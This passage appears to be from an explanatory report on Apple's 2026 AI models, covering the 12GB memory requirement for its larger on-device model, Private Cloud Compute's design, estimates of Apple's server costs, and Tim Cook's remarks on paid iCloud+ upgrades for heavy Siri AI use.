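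The best available figures come from outside Apple, in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026). Simon observed the larger model on a MacBook Pro with 48GB of memory. He recorded which parts of the model's files the Mac read, how much memory the model's processes held and how much power the chip drew. He didn't open the files because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering.

The experts were in a 4.95GB file, which is almost exactly 2 bits for each of the 20 billion parameters. Another 636MiB stayed loaded all the time. The model chose experts about every 32 tokens. Two seconds after a long request, everything together took up 2.0GiB of memory, including 0.7GiB for separate safety models that, judging by their names, screen requests. A comparable open model of the usual design took up about 15GiB.

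| | 2025 on-device model | AFM 3 Core | AFM 3 Core Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 3 billion | 3 billion | 20 billion |
| Active at a time | All | All | 1 to 4 billion |
| Bits per weight | 2 for most | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; about 2 from Simon's measurements |
| Attention cache | 8 bits, with sharing | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Memory in use | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; 2.0GiB on Simon's Mac, with safety models |

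On the Mac, Apple's model used about a third as much energy on 20 mathematics problems as the most efficient open model that Simon ran, but its answers ranked last among the four models. Apple tells developers in its guide not to use the on-device model for basic mathematics, code or logical reasoning, so it is not a substitute for a server model, even with 20 billion parameters in storage.

Simon's result also makes the 12GB requirement harder to explain by memory alone. In the budget above, the system and apps take 5.5GB. Adding 2.0GiB, or about 2.1GB, gives 7.6GB, which would fit on an 8GB phone with 0.4GB to spare. However, he measured a Mac with plenty of free memory, and he did so after the request, when memory use may already have peaked. An iPhone might also have to run the model alongside the camera or a game, either of which can use up that margin by needing much more than the 2.5GB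 assumed for apps.

### What the storage requirement shows

Apple's storage requirements give an indirect idea of the larger model's size. Devices with that model need up to 14GB, while the others need up to 8GB. On 18 September, Christoffel (2026) reported the increase from 8GB in *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models* and noted that many iPhones kept their old requirement. *Apple Intelligence Now Needs Up to 14GB of iPhone Storage* (Quintet, 2026) also described the new figure as nearly double, though the exact increase is 75 percent.

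The extra 6GB fits well with what is known about the model. It works out to 2.4 bits for each of the 20 billion parameters, slightly above the figure from Simon's file. If the 636MiB that his Mac kept loaded is in addition to that file, the total is about 5.6GB, which is even closer to 6GB.

This is good evidence that the newer devices store a much larger model, but it isn't enough to determine the parameter count, which comes from Apple. For example, a model with 12 billion parameters at 4 bits each would also take 6GB. Both requirements are upper limits, presumably rounded, and cover all the files Apple Intelligence needs, so part of the difference may come from voices or other components.

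The storage figure is an even poorer guide to memory use. An iPhone 17 Pro has 12GB of memory, so it could not load all 14GB at once even if nothing else were running. The storage requirement matters mainly to owners whose phones are nearly full. Apple warns that the total can exceed 14GB during and shortly after a software update, while the device downloads new models and removes the old ones.

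## Whether the 12GB line is a technical or a commercial choice

Apple has not explained why the larger on-device model needs 12GB of memory. At the June keynote, its software chief, Craig Federighi, said only that the model was "coming to our most capable iPhone, iPad, and Mac systems", as iDrop News' *The Best iOS 27 AI Features Will Require an iPhone 17 Pro* reported. The model may not fit in 8GB alongside iOS and open apps. Or Apple may have set the requirement to help sell more expensive phones, since it could have run the voices and dictation on its servers or made a smaller model for the iPhone 17.

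The 12GB line is partly a technical choice and partly a commercial one. The list of supported devices follows memory more closely than price, so Apple probably didn't draw the line just to sell the iPhone 17 Pro. But Apple also decided how much memory the iPhone 17 would have and has offered no substitute for the two features on 8GB phones, and those decisions were at least partly commercial.

### What the device list shows

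No device with less than 12GB runs the larger model, and every iPhone with 12GB does. The iPhone Air qualifies although it is not a Pro model, while the iPhone 16 Pro has 8GB and does not. Macs with an M3 chip, which Apple introduced in 2023, qualify if they have enough memory, but the iPhone 17, which is two years newer, does not. This pattern is hard to explain if Apple was mainly sorting devices by price or age.

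Memory can't be the only criterion, since Apple also excludes M1 and M2 devices that have enough memory. Both versions of the Vision Pro have 16GB, but only the one with the M5 chip runs the model.

The Neural Engine, the part of the chip built for AI calculations, is one possible reason for the cutoff. But a reader commenting on MacRumors' *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27* found the cutoff puzzling, because the M3's Neural Engine is only slightly better than the M2's and the big improvement came with the M4. Apple describes the model as "optimized for" its most capable chips. Perhaps its engineers tuned the model for newer chips and Apple didn't think the older ones were worth the extra work, which would be a business decision but not one aimed at iPhone 17 owners.

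Dubach points out in *On-Device AI Models Will Be The New Reason to Upgrade Your Phone* that the iPhone 17 Pro has more and faster memory than the iPhone 17. Memory speed is unlikely to be the obstacle, because the voices and dictation need only 1 billion active parameters, and the iPhone 17 already runs a 3-billion-parameter model.

### Whether the larger model would fit in 8GB

eWeek gives the usual technical explanation, that a larger model needs more room beside the operating system and active apps. This is less convincing for a model that stays mostly in storage. Simon's measurement of about 2GiB in use on a Mac suggests that an 8GB iPhone could hold the model under light use, with little to spare.

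The voice feature needs a second component, which turns the model's output into sound. *Memory Efficient Audio Synthesis with Decoupled Temporal Depth Diffusion Transformers* (Hwang, Yadla and colleagues, 2026), a November paper by Apple's engineers, reports that this component uses about 21MB of memory at its peak and produces speech 16 times faster than real time. Its memory use stays the same however long Siri speaks. So this component would not keep the feature off an 8GB phone. But the engineers worked hard to make it small, and they describe the memory it shares with the larger model as tight, which suggests that memory is scarce even on the devices that qualify.

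The larger model can also work with longer texts, which takes more memory. A developer compared the two on-device models in a test version of iOS 27 and posted the results on Apple's forum under the title *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly between iPhone 16 and iPhone 17 Pro Max*. The larger model could handle about 8,000 tokens at a time and the smaller one about 4,000. The developer gave both phones the same 50 tasks, each of which required the model to call a function in the developer's app.

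| | iPhone 16, smaller model | iPhone 17 Pro Max, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 30 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Function calls in total | 222 | 67 |
| Most calls in one task | 22 | 2 |
| Outputs that passed the developer's checks | 75.1 percent | 91.0 percent |

On the iPhone 16, the model sometimes kept calling the function until it ran out of room for more text. An Apple employee confirmed that the phones run different models and advised the developer to adapt the instructions to each. This is one app on beta software, but it shows that the 12GB requirement can affect other companies' apps as well as Siri's voices and dictation. Apple therefore also has a technical reason to set the requirement above what those two features need, since the same model has to serve apps with longer and harder tasks.

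None of this shows whether the model would run acceptably on an iPhone 17. Finding out would require testing it on an 8GB iPhone with a demanding app open. Apple could run such a test but has not published one.

### Servers or a smaller model

Apple already uses servers for much of Apple Intelligence. Gadget Hacks, citing 9to5Mac, wrote that devices without the larger model would get many of the same advanced features through Private Cloud Compute, but more slowly. Apple could in principle do the same for the voices. *Proposing Expressive Siri Offload via Private Cloud Compute (PCC) for 8GB Devices*, a user's post on Apple's developer forum, argues that people who rely on synthetic speech for accessibility should not need a new phone. The user reported that the voices were still unavailable on an iPhone 16 Pro as of the first beta of iOS 27.3.

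The same user argued that an 8GB phone must be able to run the voices because Apple Intelligence already takes up 6.21GB on it. That figure measures storage, so it doesn't show whether the larger model fits in memory.

If a server generated Siri's speech, Siri would lose the new voice whenever the connection failed, and a delay that hardly matters in a written answer can be annoying in speech. When a server already writes the answer, it could send the audio with the text, so the extra delay might be small. Dictation would be harder because the phone would have to send the user's voice continuously to show the words as they are spoken. Apple would also have to pay for server time whenever someone used either feature, which it avoids by running them on the phone. Cost is therefore a plausible commercial reason for not offering a server version.

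The other alternative is a smaller model, and Google's free dictation app, AI Edge Eloquent, is already an example on the iPhone. It removes each "um" and mid-sentence correction, and it works offline. Google says the app does not require "the latest flagship smartphone", and it supports iOS versions as old as iOS 16. So polished dictation does not in itself need 12GB of memory.

Eloquent differs somewhat from Apple's dictation, however. At launch, users had to dictate inside the Eloquent app because Google had not yet released a keyboard for use in other apps. Apple's dictation has to work while any other app is open, which leaves it less memory. heise online's *Based on Gemma* also notes that Eloquent needs the cloud for its more advanced functions. Without a side-by-side test, it is unclear how much accuracy Apple would have to give up to offer something similar on the iPhone 17.

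### Google's 12GB requirement

Google set the same memory requirement for the most advanced AI on its own phones a month before Apple did. Google's Android site says Gemini Intelligence, a set of Android features that carry out tasks for the user, needs at least 12GB of memory, a flagship chip and version 3 or later of Gemini Nano, Google's on-device model. As with Apple's M2 computers, enough memory alone does not qualify a device. *Gemini Intelligence requirements mean most Android phones are going to miss out* (Android Authority, 2026) reported in May that the Pixel 9 series and Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold 7 did not meet the criteria. 9to5Google was less certain because the list of phones it had seen concerned developers' access to Gemini Nano and might change with a later update.

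Google's budget phone, the Pixel 10a, has too little memory for Gemini Intelligence. Google (2026) launched it on 18 February with 8GB and advertised its "helpful Google AI". Three months later, Android Authority's *Gemini Intelligence exposes the problem with Google's 7-year Pixel promise* listed it among the phones that would miss out.

Google, which has its own models, also set the line at 12GB, which makes the technical explanation more plausible. But Google sells expensive phones too, and its conditions include five operating system upgrades and six years of security updates, which have nothing to do with whether a model fits in memory. Google's requirement therefore partly defines what counts as a premium phone, and Apple's may as well.

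### The 2024 precedent

Apple Intelligence required 8GB of memory when Apple introduced it in 2024. The iPhone 15 Pro had enough, but the iPhone 15 had only 6GB. Apple said more about its reasons then. MacTrast (2024) reported that John Giannandrea, who led Apple's AI work, cited the device's bandwidth, the size of its Neural Engine and its general power. He conceded that the models could in theory run on a very old device, but said it would be "so slow that it would not be useful".

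Gizmodo put the iPhone 15 Pro's Neural Engine at 35 trillion operations a second, about twice the iPhone 15's speed, but Apple Intelligence also ran on the M1, whose Neural Engine performs only 11 trillion. Cult of Mac made this comparison and told Apple to "stop being vague" and publish the actual requirements. Every M1 computer has at least 8GB of memory, so memory explains the 2024 list of supported devices better than the processing speed Giannandrea emphasised.

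In an interview, the blogger John Gruber asked Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, whether the cutoff was a scheme to sell new iPhones. Joswiak answered "No, not at all", according to TechRadar's *Apple Intelligence isn't just a way to force you into an early iPhone upgrade*. He argued that Apple would otherwise have limited the features to its newest Macs and iPads too. That was a good argument when Macs from 2020 qualified, but it would be weaker today because the larger model excludes the older Macs and iPads.

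A real technical limit can still be good for sales. Fortune (2024) reported that Apple believed the new features could help sell that year's iPhones, which would be the only models besides the 15 Pro line to support those features.

### Memory prices and the standard iPhone 18

Memory became much more expensive in 2026 because new AI data centres need huge amounts of it. In June, Apple raised the prices of Macs and iPads to cover the cost. Tim Cook, then still chief executive, defended the increase on 30 July by calling the situation "a 100-year flood on the memory pricing" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call*). Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung make nearly all the memory of this type, known as DRAM. Cook said that more suppliers would help with supply and perhaps with prices, and that Apple was "evaluating all options".

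Phone makers are bidding for memory against customers with very large budgets. *Tim Cook takes his final earnings call as Apple feels the supply pain* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Amazon raised its planned investment for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion because of higher memory costs.

Expensive memory matters most for cheaper phones. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that memory costs Apple $10 a gigabyte. Going from 8GB to 12GB then adds $40 to the cost of every phone, which is 5 percent of an $800 price and 3.3 percent of a $1,200 one. For 50 million phones, the added cost is $2 billion. Apple can raise the price, accept a lower profit or keep the memory at 8GB. When memory is also scarce, every gigabyte Apple puts in a cheaper phone is one it can't put in a more profitable model.

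The price rises of 2026 do not explain why the iPhone 17 has 8GB of memory, because the phone went on sale in September 2025 and Apple must have settled its design well before then. Apple gave the iPhone Air and the Pro models 12GB at the same time, so it could have put 12GB in the iPhone 17 at a higher cost. It is not publicly known whether Apple already knew that its 2026 model would need the extra memory.

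The next standard iPhone may show whether Apple wants to keep the larger AI model for expensive phones. *The iPhone 17 Can't Do This With Siri. The iPhone 18 Will* (MacRumors, 2026) predicts that the iPhone 18 will have 12GB of memory, enough to support the two missing features. In August, *Apple May Delay the iPhone 18 Until 2027* (Clarke, 2026) relayed reports from Taiwan that Apple would release the Pro models in September and the standard iPhone 18 in the first quarter of 2027. Executives at Pegatron, which assembles phones, had linked changes in the industry's schedule to shortages of memory and other chips. Apple did release the Pro models in September without the standard one, but it has not confirmed the standard model's memory or release date.

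If the reports are right, Apple will add memory to its cheaper phone while memory is unusually expensive. That would count against the idea that it wants to reserve the features for Pro buyers. It would also give iPhone 17 owners a reason to upgrade.

Apple has another commercial reason to put the larger model on more devices. On the July call, Cook described running some requests on the device as "sort of a competitive weapon", and a phone that can handle more requests itself relies less on Apple's servers.

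### The complaint of iPhone 17 owners

Apple announced the 12GB requirement nine months after releasing the iPhone 17, which was still its current standard model and was sold as supporting Apple Intelligence. Owners of the iPhone 15 were in the same position in June 2024, nine months after that phone's release, and they missed out on far more features.

The iPhone 17 has kept all its features, and Apple never promised the new voices or dictation for it. The stronger part of the complaint is that Apple has traditionally left memory out of its iPhone specifications, so a buyer choosing between an iPhone 17 and an iPhone Air in 2025 could easily miss a difference that later decided which AI model the phone could run.

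### The $250 million settlement

Apple has agreed to pay $250 million to settle a US class action about Siri, but the case concerns an earlier promise. Apple demonstrated a more personal Siri in June 2024 and advertised it with the iPhone 16 that September. It postponed the features in March 2025 and withdrew the advertisements, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026). The suit, Landsheft v. Apple, accused the company of false advertising and unfair competition.

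The settlement covers about 36 million US owners who bought iPhone 16 or iPhone 15 Pro models between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025, The Next Web reported. They can receive between $25 and $95 per device, depending on how many people claim. Even before legal fees, the $250 million fund could pay the lower amount for only 10 million devices. The court had not yet given final approval when claims opened, according to AARP's *How to Claim Up to $95 From Apple's $250 Million Settlement*. The deal does not cover separate suits by investors, who say the delays hurt Apple's share price, Law360 noted.

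No iPhone 17 buyer is eligible, because the phone came out almost six months after the purchase period ended. The legal complaint also differs. iPhone 16 buyers said Apple had advertised features their phones did not get, and those phones have since received the new Siri with iOS 27. iPhone 17 buyers are missing features that Apple first announced after the phone was on sale, and from the start Apple listed only other models as supporting them.

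## What happens on Apple's servers, and what it costs Apple

When Siri AI needs a server model, the device sends the request to Private Cloud Compute, and Apple pays for the processing. A request with several steps can go back and forth between the device and the server several times. Apple has not published the cost. Under the assumptions in the estimate below, Apple pays between about $37 million and $5.3 billion a year, and a small share of heavy users could account for most of it.

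### How a request reaches a server

When Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, it described how a request travels from a device to its servers. Once the device determines that a request needs a server model, it obtains the encryption keys of several servers and checks that each one runs software Apple has made public. It then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. A relay run by another company forwards the request, which hides the device's IP address from Apple. The request carries a single-use credential that proves it is legitimate without identifying the user. One of the servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and deletes the data.

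Apple could also use the credentials to enforce the daily caps without learning what users ask, by giving each device a fixed number of credentials a day. It has not said whether it does this.

### Why one question can take several trips

The index of a phone's contents is on the phone, so a server model can search it only by sending the device a request and waiting for the results. Developers call this a tool call. The model outputs a short structured instruction that names an action and its details, and the device carries it out.

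Take the earlier request to find the confirmation number for a hotel in Lisbon and send it to a friend. Apple has not published the sequence for such a request, but models that use tools generally work like this:

| Trip | What the device sends | What the server model returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request and a list of actions the phone can perform | An instruction to search the mail for a hotel in Lisbon |
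| 2 | The two bookings that the search found | An instruction to search messages for the travel companion |
| 3 | The messages that the search found | A text to the friend with the right confirmation number, and an instruction to send it |
| 4 | A report that the text has gone out | A short reply for Siri to speak |

The number of trips depends on the design. The model could save one trip by asking for both searches in its first reply, and the phone could save another by confirming by itself that the text was sent. A failed search would add one. A question about the next solar eclipse might take a single trip, since the web search doesn't need anything from the phone.

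Later trips can also involve more work than the first. If the server deletes everything after each reply, the device has to send the earlier material again every time. For example, if the request and the list of actions take up 2,000 tokens and each search adds 1,000, the four trips contain about 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 4,000 tokens. The server processes about 13,000 tokens in total, even though the text without repeats is only about 4,000 tokens long. Apple may have found a way to keep the material on the server until the task is finished, but it has not described one.

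### The privacy guarantees

The device may have to send private emails and messages along with the question, so the user depends on what the server does with them. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, a June 2026 post by its security engineers, names five requirements for the system. In plain terms, they mean:

- Stateless computation: the server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
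- Enforceable guarantees: the hardware and software enforce the promises, which therefore don't rest on company policy alone.
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no special way into a running server, even to repair a fault.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't go after one chosen user's data without attacking the system as a whole.
- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

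Until June 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). It now also uses Google Cloud, Google's computer rental business, but only for AFM 3 Cloud Pro.

Apple says the same five requirements apply in Google's data centres. Apple has less control over the hardware there, so it relies on confidential computing, in which the processor isolates and encrypts data in use so that the machine's owner can't read it. Nvidia provides this on the Blackwell chips that run the model, and Intel provides it on the main processors. Google adds its Titan security chip and, according to Google Cloud, open-source host software that it developed with Apple. Two Google engineers, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), describe the result as a jointly built serving platform.

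Apple adds other safeguards to confidential computing, because an attacker with access to the machine might get around it. It records every piece of Google hardware in the system in a log that it can add to but not delete from. For the parts that could leak user data if someone tampered with them, security components from at least two independent suppliers must attest to the software. Apple also controls which software runs, and its devices send data only to servers running software it has approved.

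These protections are strong in theory, and Apple publishes the software so others can look for flaws, but the Google part is new. Apple said in June it would add the full set of protections gradually during the summer test period, so early testers may have used these servers before every protection was in place.

### Which features use which server model

AFM 3 Cloud is a mixture-of-experts model that Apple optimised for speed and efficiency. Apple also divides it into parallel tracks that can work separately for part of the calculation, so the chips spend less time waiting for each other. Apple's graders found AFM 3 Cloud Pro 14 percent better than AFM 3 Cloud at mathematics. Apple has not disclosed the size of either model, so the extra cost of a request to Cloud Pro cannot be calculated from the design.

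In a September notice, Apple listed the main features that rely on server models. The table shows which models these features use, as far as Apple's descriptions allow.

| Feature | Server model |
|---|---|
| Siri AI | AFM 3 Cloud or AFM 3 Cloud Pro; Apple has not said which requests go to which |
| Clean Up, Extend and Spatial Reframing in Photos | ADM 3 Cloud (Image) |
| Image Playground | ADM 3 Cloud (Image) |
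| Shortcuts | AFM 3 Cloud and AFM 3 Cloud Pro |
| Other companies' apps | Apple Foundation Models in Private Cloud Compute; the notice does not say which |

Shortcuts is Apple's app for automating tasks, and a shortcut can include a step that sends text to one of the two server models. This can become expensive for Apple because a shortcut can run many times a day without anyone typing a question. For example, a shortcut that summarises each incoming email would send 80 requests on a day with 80 emails.

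Other companies' apps could create a similar problem. Developers decide how often their apps call Apple's server models, but the models run on servers that Apple owns or rents.

### Why a server request costs more than on-device work

Apple pays almost nothing when a phone answers a question by itself, because the owner has already bought the processor and memory and pays for the electricity. When a server answers, Apple has to pay for four things.

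The first is processor time. A phone reads the model's weights from memory for one user at a time, but a server can process requests from many users in one pass over the weights, so it spends less time on each. Longer requests and longer answers still take more time.

Apple also needs enough servers for the busiest part of the day. If demand at the peak is three times the average, two thirds of the capacity is idle on average, and the hardware cost per request is three times what it would be with steady demand. Having users in different time zones evens out demand somewhat, but Siri AI started in US English, so its early users were probably concentrated in a few time zones. When Apple rents servers from Google, Google may carry the risk of idle machines, but it will presumably charge Apple for that.

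Servers also need electricity to run and to stay cool. Finally, Apple has to pay Google for its technology and the use of its data centres.

On 2 November 2026, Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, told analysts that the cloud costs of Siri AI would count towards the cost of sales of Services, the division that includes iCloud and the App Store (quoted in Snell, 2026, *He admit it!*). Apple also treats part of the price of each new device as payment for Siri AI and records it as revenue gradually over the device's life. For example, if Apple assigned $20 of an iPhone's price to Siri AI and expected the phone to last four years, it would record $5 a year. Apple did the same for Maps, iCloud and the older Siri.

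The phone's price therefore covers some server use, but Apple's costs continue for as long as the owner uses the phone. Rijo (2026) points out in *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* that, on the same call, Apple gave no figures for the number of Siri AI users, the cost of the servers or the share of the work that Google's data centres handle.

### The payment to Google and Apple's capital spending

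The best-known figure for the Google deal is about $1 billion a year. Bloomberg reported it in November 2025, two months before the companies announced their collaboration, and neither company has confirmed it. Bloomberg also reported that the Gemini-based model would run on Apple's own servers. Apple now runs AFM 3 Cloud Pro in Google's data centres, so the $1 billion may not include rent for those machines, and the total could be higher.

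Apple spends far less on its own data centres than its rivals do. Its capital spending on buildings and equipment of all kinds was about $9 billion in the fiscal year that ended on 26 September 2026. Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon together spent more than $600 billion on AI chips and data centres over four quarters, according to *Apple's (NASDAQ: AAPL) $9 Billion Capex Bet* (Prior, 2026). *Apple's capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (MacDailyNews, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent more than five times Apple's annual figure in a single quarter.

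Apple's capital spending fell from $12.7 billion the year before, although it was preparing to release an assistant that relies on servers. When an analyst asked whether this might change, John Ternus, Cook's successor as chief executive, said Apple was "spending what we need to spend".

However, the comparison exaggerates the difference in AI spending. Rivals such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google build data centres partly to rent them to other companies, and Apple is now one of Google's customers. The rent Apple pays is an operating cost, so it does not appear in Apple's capital spending. Apple's research and development costs, which include work on AI models and chips, rose by 32 percent to $45.8 billion.

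Large long-term contracts for data centres would probably have increased Apple's purchase commitments. The investment newsletter capefearadvisors looked for such an increase and found none. Apple's commitments for more than a year ahead fell from $33.2 billion in December 2025 to $27.6 billion in June 2026. But a contract under which Apple pays Google only for what it uses might not count as a fixed commitment, so a large bill is still possible.

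### A cost estimate

The annual cost of the servers depends on four numbers:

cost per day = users × server requests per user × trips per request × cost per trip

Apple has not published any of them, so the estimate below uses a low and a high assumption for each. The cost per trip is the number of tokens the model reads and writes multiplied by an assumed price for each, loosely based on what AI companies have charged developers for their smaller models. Those prices have to cover idle capacity and electricity as well as processor time.

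| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Users of server features each day | 100 million | 300 million |
| Server requests per user per day | 1 | 3 |
| Trips per request | 2 | 4 |
| Tokens read per trip | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Tokens written per trip | 250 | 500 |
| Price per million tokens read | $0.10 | $0.40 |
| Price per million tokens written | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Cost per trip | $0.0005 | $0.004 |
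| Trips per day | 200 million | 3.6 billion |
| Cost per day | $100,000 | $14.4 million |
| Cost per year | $36.5 million | $5.26 billion |
| Cost per user per year | $0.37 | $17.52 |

The high case is 144 times the low one. The largest contributor is the cost per trip, which varies by a factor of eight.

The low case assumes 100 million server requests a day, and the high case 900 million. Ternus said in November that Siri as a whole, old and new, receives more than 2.5 billion requests a day, so the two cases are 4 and 36 percent of that number. The high figure seems too high for late 2026, when many Siri requests are still timers and phone calls and many devices still have the old Siri. Apple had more than 2.5 billion active devices in January 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reports Record-Setting 1Q 2026 Results* (2026), but many are too old for Siri AI, and many people own several.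 Apple declined to say that month what share of its users' phones could run the new Siri, saying only that it was growing, as Fortune (2026) reported. The high figure could become realistic as people replace their phones. Ternus also said that Siri AI mainly responds to requests today but that its design leaves room for more. If it starts to do things without being asked, the number of server requests could grow quickly.

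Apple could afford even the high case. Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports Services revenue of $30.7 billion and cost of sales of $7.5 billion for the quarter to 27 June 2026, before Siri AI was released. That is a gross margin of about 76 percent. Adding three months of the high-case bill, $1.3 billion, would have reduced the margin to about 71 percent. Investors would notice the fall, but Services would still be very profitable. The low case would not visibly change the margin.

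The estimate counts every trip as text, although creating or editing an image probably takes more computing than a short answer. It also leaves out any fixed fee Apple pays Google for Gemini technology. If that fee is $1 billion a year, it is 27 times the server bill in the low case, and Apple would save little by limiting use of the assistant. In the high case, the servers cost much more than the fee, and limits could save a lot of money.

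### Heavy users

People use such a service unevenly, which an average doesn't show. In the high case, users cause an average of 12 trips a day each. This would be true if 90 percent of users caused 5 trips each and the other 10 percent caused 75, for example because they run shortcuts all day or generate many images.

| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 90 percent | 10 percent |
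| Trips per user per day | 5 | 75 |
| Cost per user per year | $7.30 | $109.50 |
| Total cost per year | $1.97 billion | $3.29 billion |
| Share of the bill | 37.5 percent | 62.5 percent |

Apple has not published how usage is distributed among its users, so the 10 percent is only an example, but it shows why a company might prefer a daily cap to a general charge. With an imaginary cap of 25 trips a day, nine out of ten users would never reach the limit, and the annual bill would fall by $2.19 billion, or 42 percent. If some heavy users paid for more trips, Apple would save less but earn revenue.

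A usage cap can also reduce the number of servers Apple needs if heavy users are active at the busiest times. A shortcut that runs at night uses capacity that would otherwise be idle, so it costs Apple less than the average server request.

### How on-device processing lowers the bill

Apple saves money each time a device avoids a trip to its servers. In the high case, if the phone handled one of the four trips in each request, Apple would save a quarter of the bill, or $1.3 billion a year. The user's daily allowance would also last longer, which may link the memory requirement to the usage limits.

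Those savings alone would hardly justify more memory in every phone. At the $10 a gigabyte assumed earlier, going from 8GB to 12GB costs Apple $40 per phone. If the larger model halved an average user's server use in the high case, Apple would save $8.76 a year and need more than four and a half years to recover the $40. For a heavy user, Apple would save about $55 a year and recover the cost in about nine months. In the low case, Apple would not recover the $40 during the life of the phone.

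The larger model's voices and dictation don't replace any of the trips in the Lisbon example, but they would add trips if Apple provided them from a server. Suppose Apple did so for the iPhone 17 and an owner dictated ten messages a day, each needing one trip. In the high case, that owner's daily trips would rise from 12 to 22. If each added trip cost as much as the others, dictation alone would cost Apple another $14.60 a year for that phone.

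## What Tim Cook said about paying for heavy use

On 30 July 2026, Tim Cook told analysts that people who use Siri AI a lot would be able to pay for more usage through iCloud+. He gave no prices or limits and did not mention a separate Siri subscription. Some reports took him to mean a new charge on top of existing iCloud+ plans. In November, Apple instead added higher limits to most of those plans.

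### The exchange on the July call

Cook was speaking on Apple's quarterly earnings call, his last as chief executive before John Ternus took over on 1 September. Michael Ng, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, asked what Apple had learned from the public test version of iOS 27, released earlier that month, and whether Siri AI would help sell iPhones over the holidays. He also asked how usage so far was affecting Apple's thinking about computing costs and about recovering some of them through iCloud+. Neither Cook nor his finance chief had mentioned iCloud+ in their opening remarks.

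Snell (2026) published a full transcript in *One last time, this is Tim*. Cook spent the first half of his answer on how well developers, reviewers and the public had received Siri AI. On costs, he said it was early and he didn't want to claim Apple had a "complete plan". He expected some people to want to use the assistant heavily, and said Apple would have "some kind of upgrade possibilities" so that they could "buy up the stack" on iCloud+. Apple would see how many did. Buying up the stack presumably means choosing a more expensive iCloud+ plan.

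Cook returned to the subject later in the call, when Wamsi Mohan of Bank of America asked whether Siri AI would raise Apple's capital spending relative to its sales. Cook said the cost of Siri AI remained to be seen, but that people who used it a lot could also "move up on an iCloud plan". He called the balance between the cost and these upgrades "a bit uncertain".

Neither answer included a price, the size of the free allowance or a starting date. Cook also didn't say whether people who already paid for iCloud+ would get more use without paying again, and most of the later disagreement was about this point. He gave no usage figures from the beta, although Ng had asked what Apple had learned from it. Those figures might not have reflected typical use anyway, since people who install test software probably try new features more often than the average iPhone owner.

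Ng asked only about recovering some of the cost of the servers. Cook did not promise that upgrades would pay for them, and he set no target.

### What Apple had already announced

Seven weeks earlier, in a short notice published with its June announcements, Apple said that some Apple Intelligence features, including image generation, had daily limits because they relied on "powerful server models", and that most iCloud+ plans came with increased access. MacRumors inferred from the word "most" that the cheapest plan, at $0.99 a month, might not qualify. Apple sells five sizes of plan in the US (50GB, 200GB, 2TB, 6TB and 12TB), and three of the five would also be "most", so the 200GB plan might not qualify either.

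Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, had also mentioned the limits at the June keynote. He presented the higher limits as another benefit of iCloud+, although some people had expected a new subscription, perhaps called "Siri+", according to iDrop News' *Will Apple Charge for Siri AI?*. The same article quotes Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, who predicted that Apple would eventually limit the more conversational features and then charge for them, "just like with ChatGPT".

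MacRumors' *iCloud+ Is Starting to Look Like Apple's Paid AI Tier* reported in the summer that Amit Daryanani, an analyst at Evercore ISI, called the limits a potential "monetization lever". He suggested that Apple could later add more AI features to iCloud+ or to Apple One, its subscription bundle. Daryanani asked the first questions on the July call, but they were about supply shortages and memory prices.

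The general plan was therefore public before Cook spoke. He added that it would apply to Siri AI. In June, Apple had given image generation as its example, and Image Playground is not part of the assistant. When Cook told Mohan about people using "it" a lot, he almost certainly meant Siri AI, because he had just referred to its cost. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, called his comments the first on-the-record confirmation that Apple planned to charge for any part of the new Siri. That seems right if "any part" means heavy use rather than particular functions.

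### What the headlines added

MacRumors published *Apple Plans Paid iCloud+ Upgrades for Heavy AI Users* (2026) on the day of the call, with a headline close to Cook's words. MacRumors also suggested that Apple might sell iCloud+ add-ons specifically for AI, which Cook had not said. It expected Siri AI itself to remain free and thought Apple might announce prices with iOS 27 in September. Apple released iOS 27 that month without announcing prices.

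Techlicious changed the meaning more, telling readers that some features of the new Siri might not be available unless they paid extra. Cook had talked about how much people use the assistant, not which features they get. Someone who asks Siri AI three or four questions a day could probably use every feature for free under a usage limit, but might have to pay for some of them if Apple charged by feature.

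The site also guessed that users would have to pay for image and video generation, and for AI agents that carry out complicated, multi-step tasks. Image generation was a safe guess, since Apple had named it in June. The rest was speculation, as was the advice to budget for a possible monthly cost. A reader commenting on the MacRumors report wondered whether the new Siri would be worth $10 a month, a figure that did not come from Apple.

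### A larger plan or an extra charge

Ben Lovejoy made the best case for expecting a new charge, in 9to5Mac's *Heavy Siri AI usage could cost more than we expected*. He wrote that people had previously generally assumed an iCloud+ subscription would be enough, perhaps with a higher limit on each larger plan. After Cook's answer to Ng, he thought it possible that customers would need a subscription just to buy an add-on that raised the limit. He argued that Cook could have said so clearly if higher limits came with iCloud+, and the vague language made him suspect bad news. He allowed that Apple might not have decided yet, and that the charge might not affect most users.

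Gurman disagreed. He wrote that the plan "isn't new" and had been Apple's since June, according to MacRumors' *2TB iCloud+ Plan to Feature Another Key Benefit With iOS 27*. He also said that 2TB plans would have higher limits for both Siri AI and Apple Intelligence, though MacRumors noted that Apple had not confirmed this.

For customers, the two readings lead to quite different bills.

| Customer who wants more use | If larger plans include higher limits | If Apple sells an add-on |
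|---|---|---|
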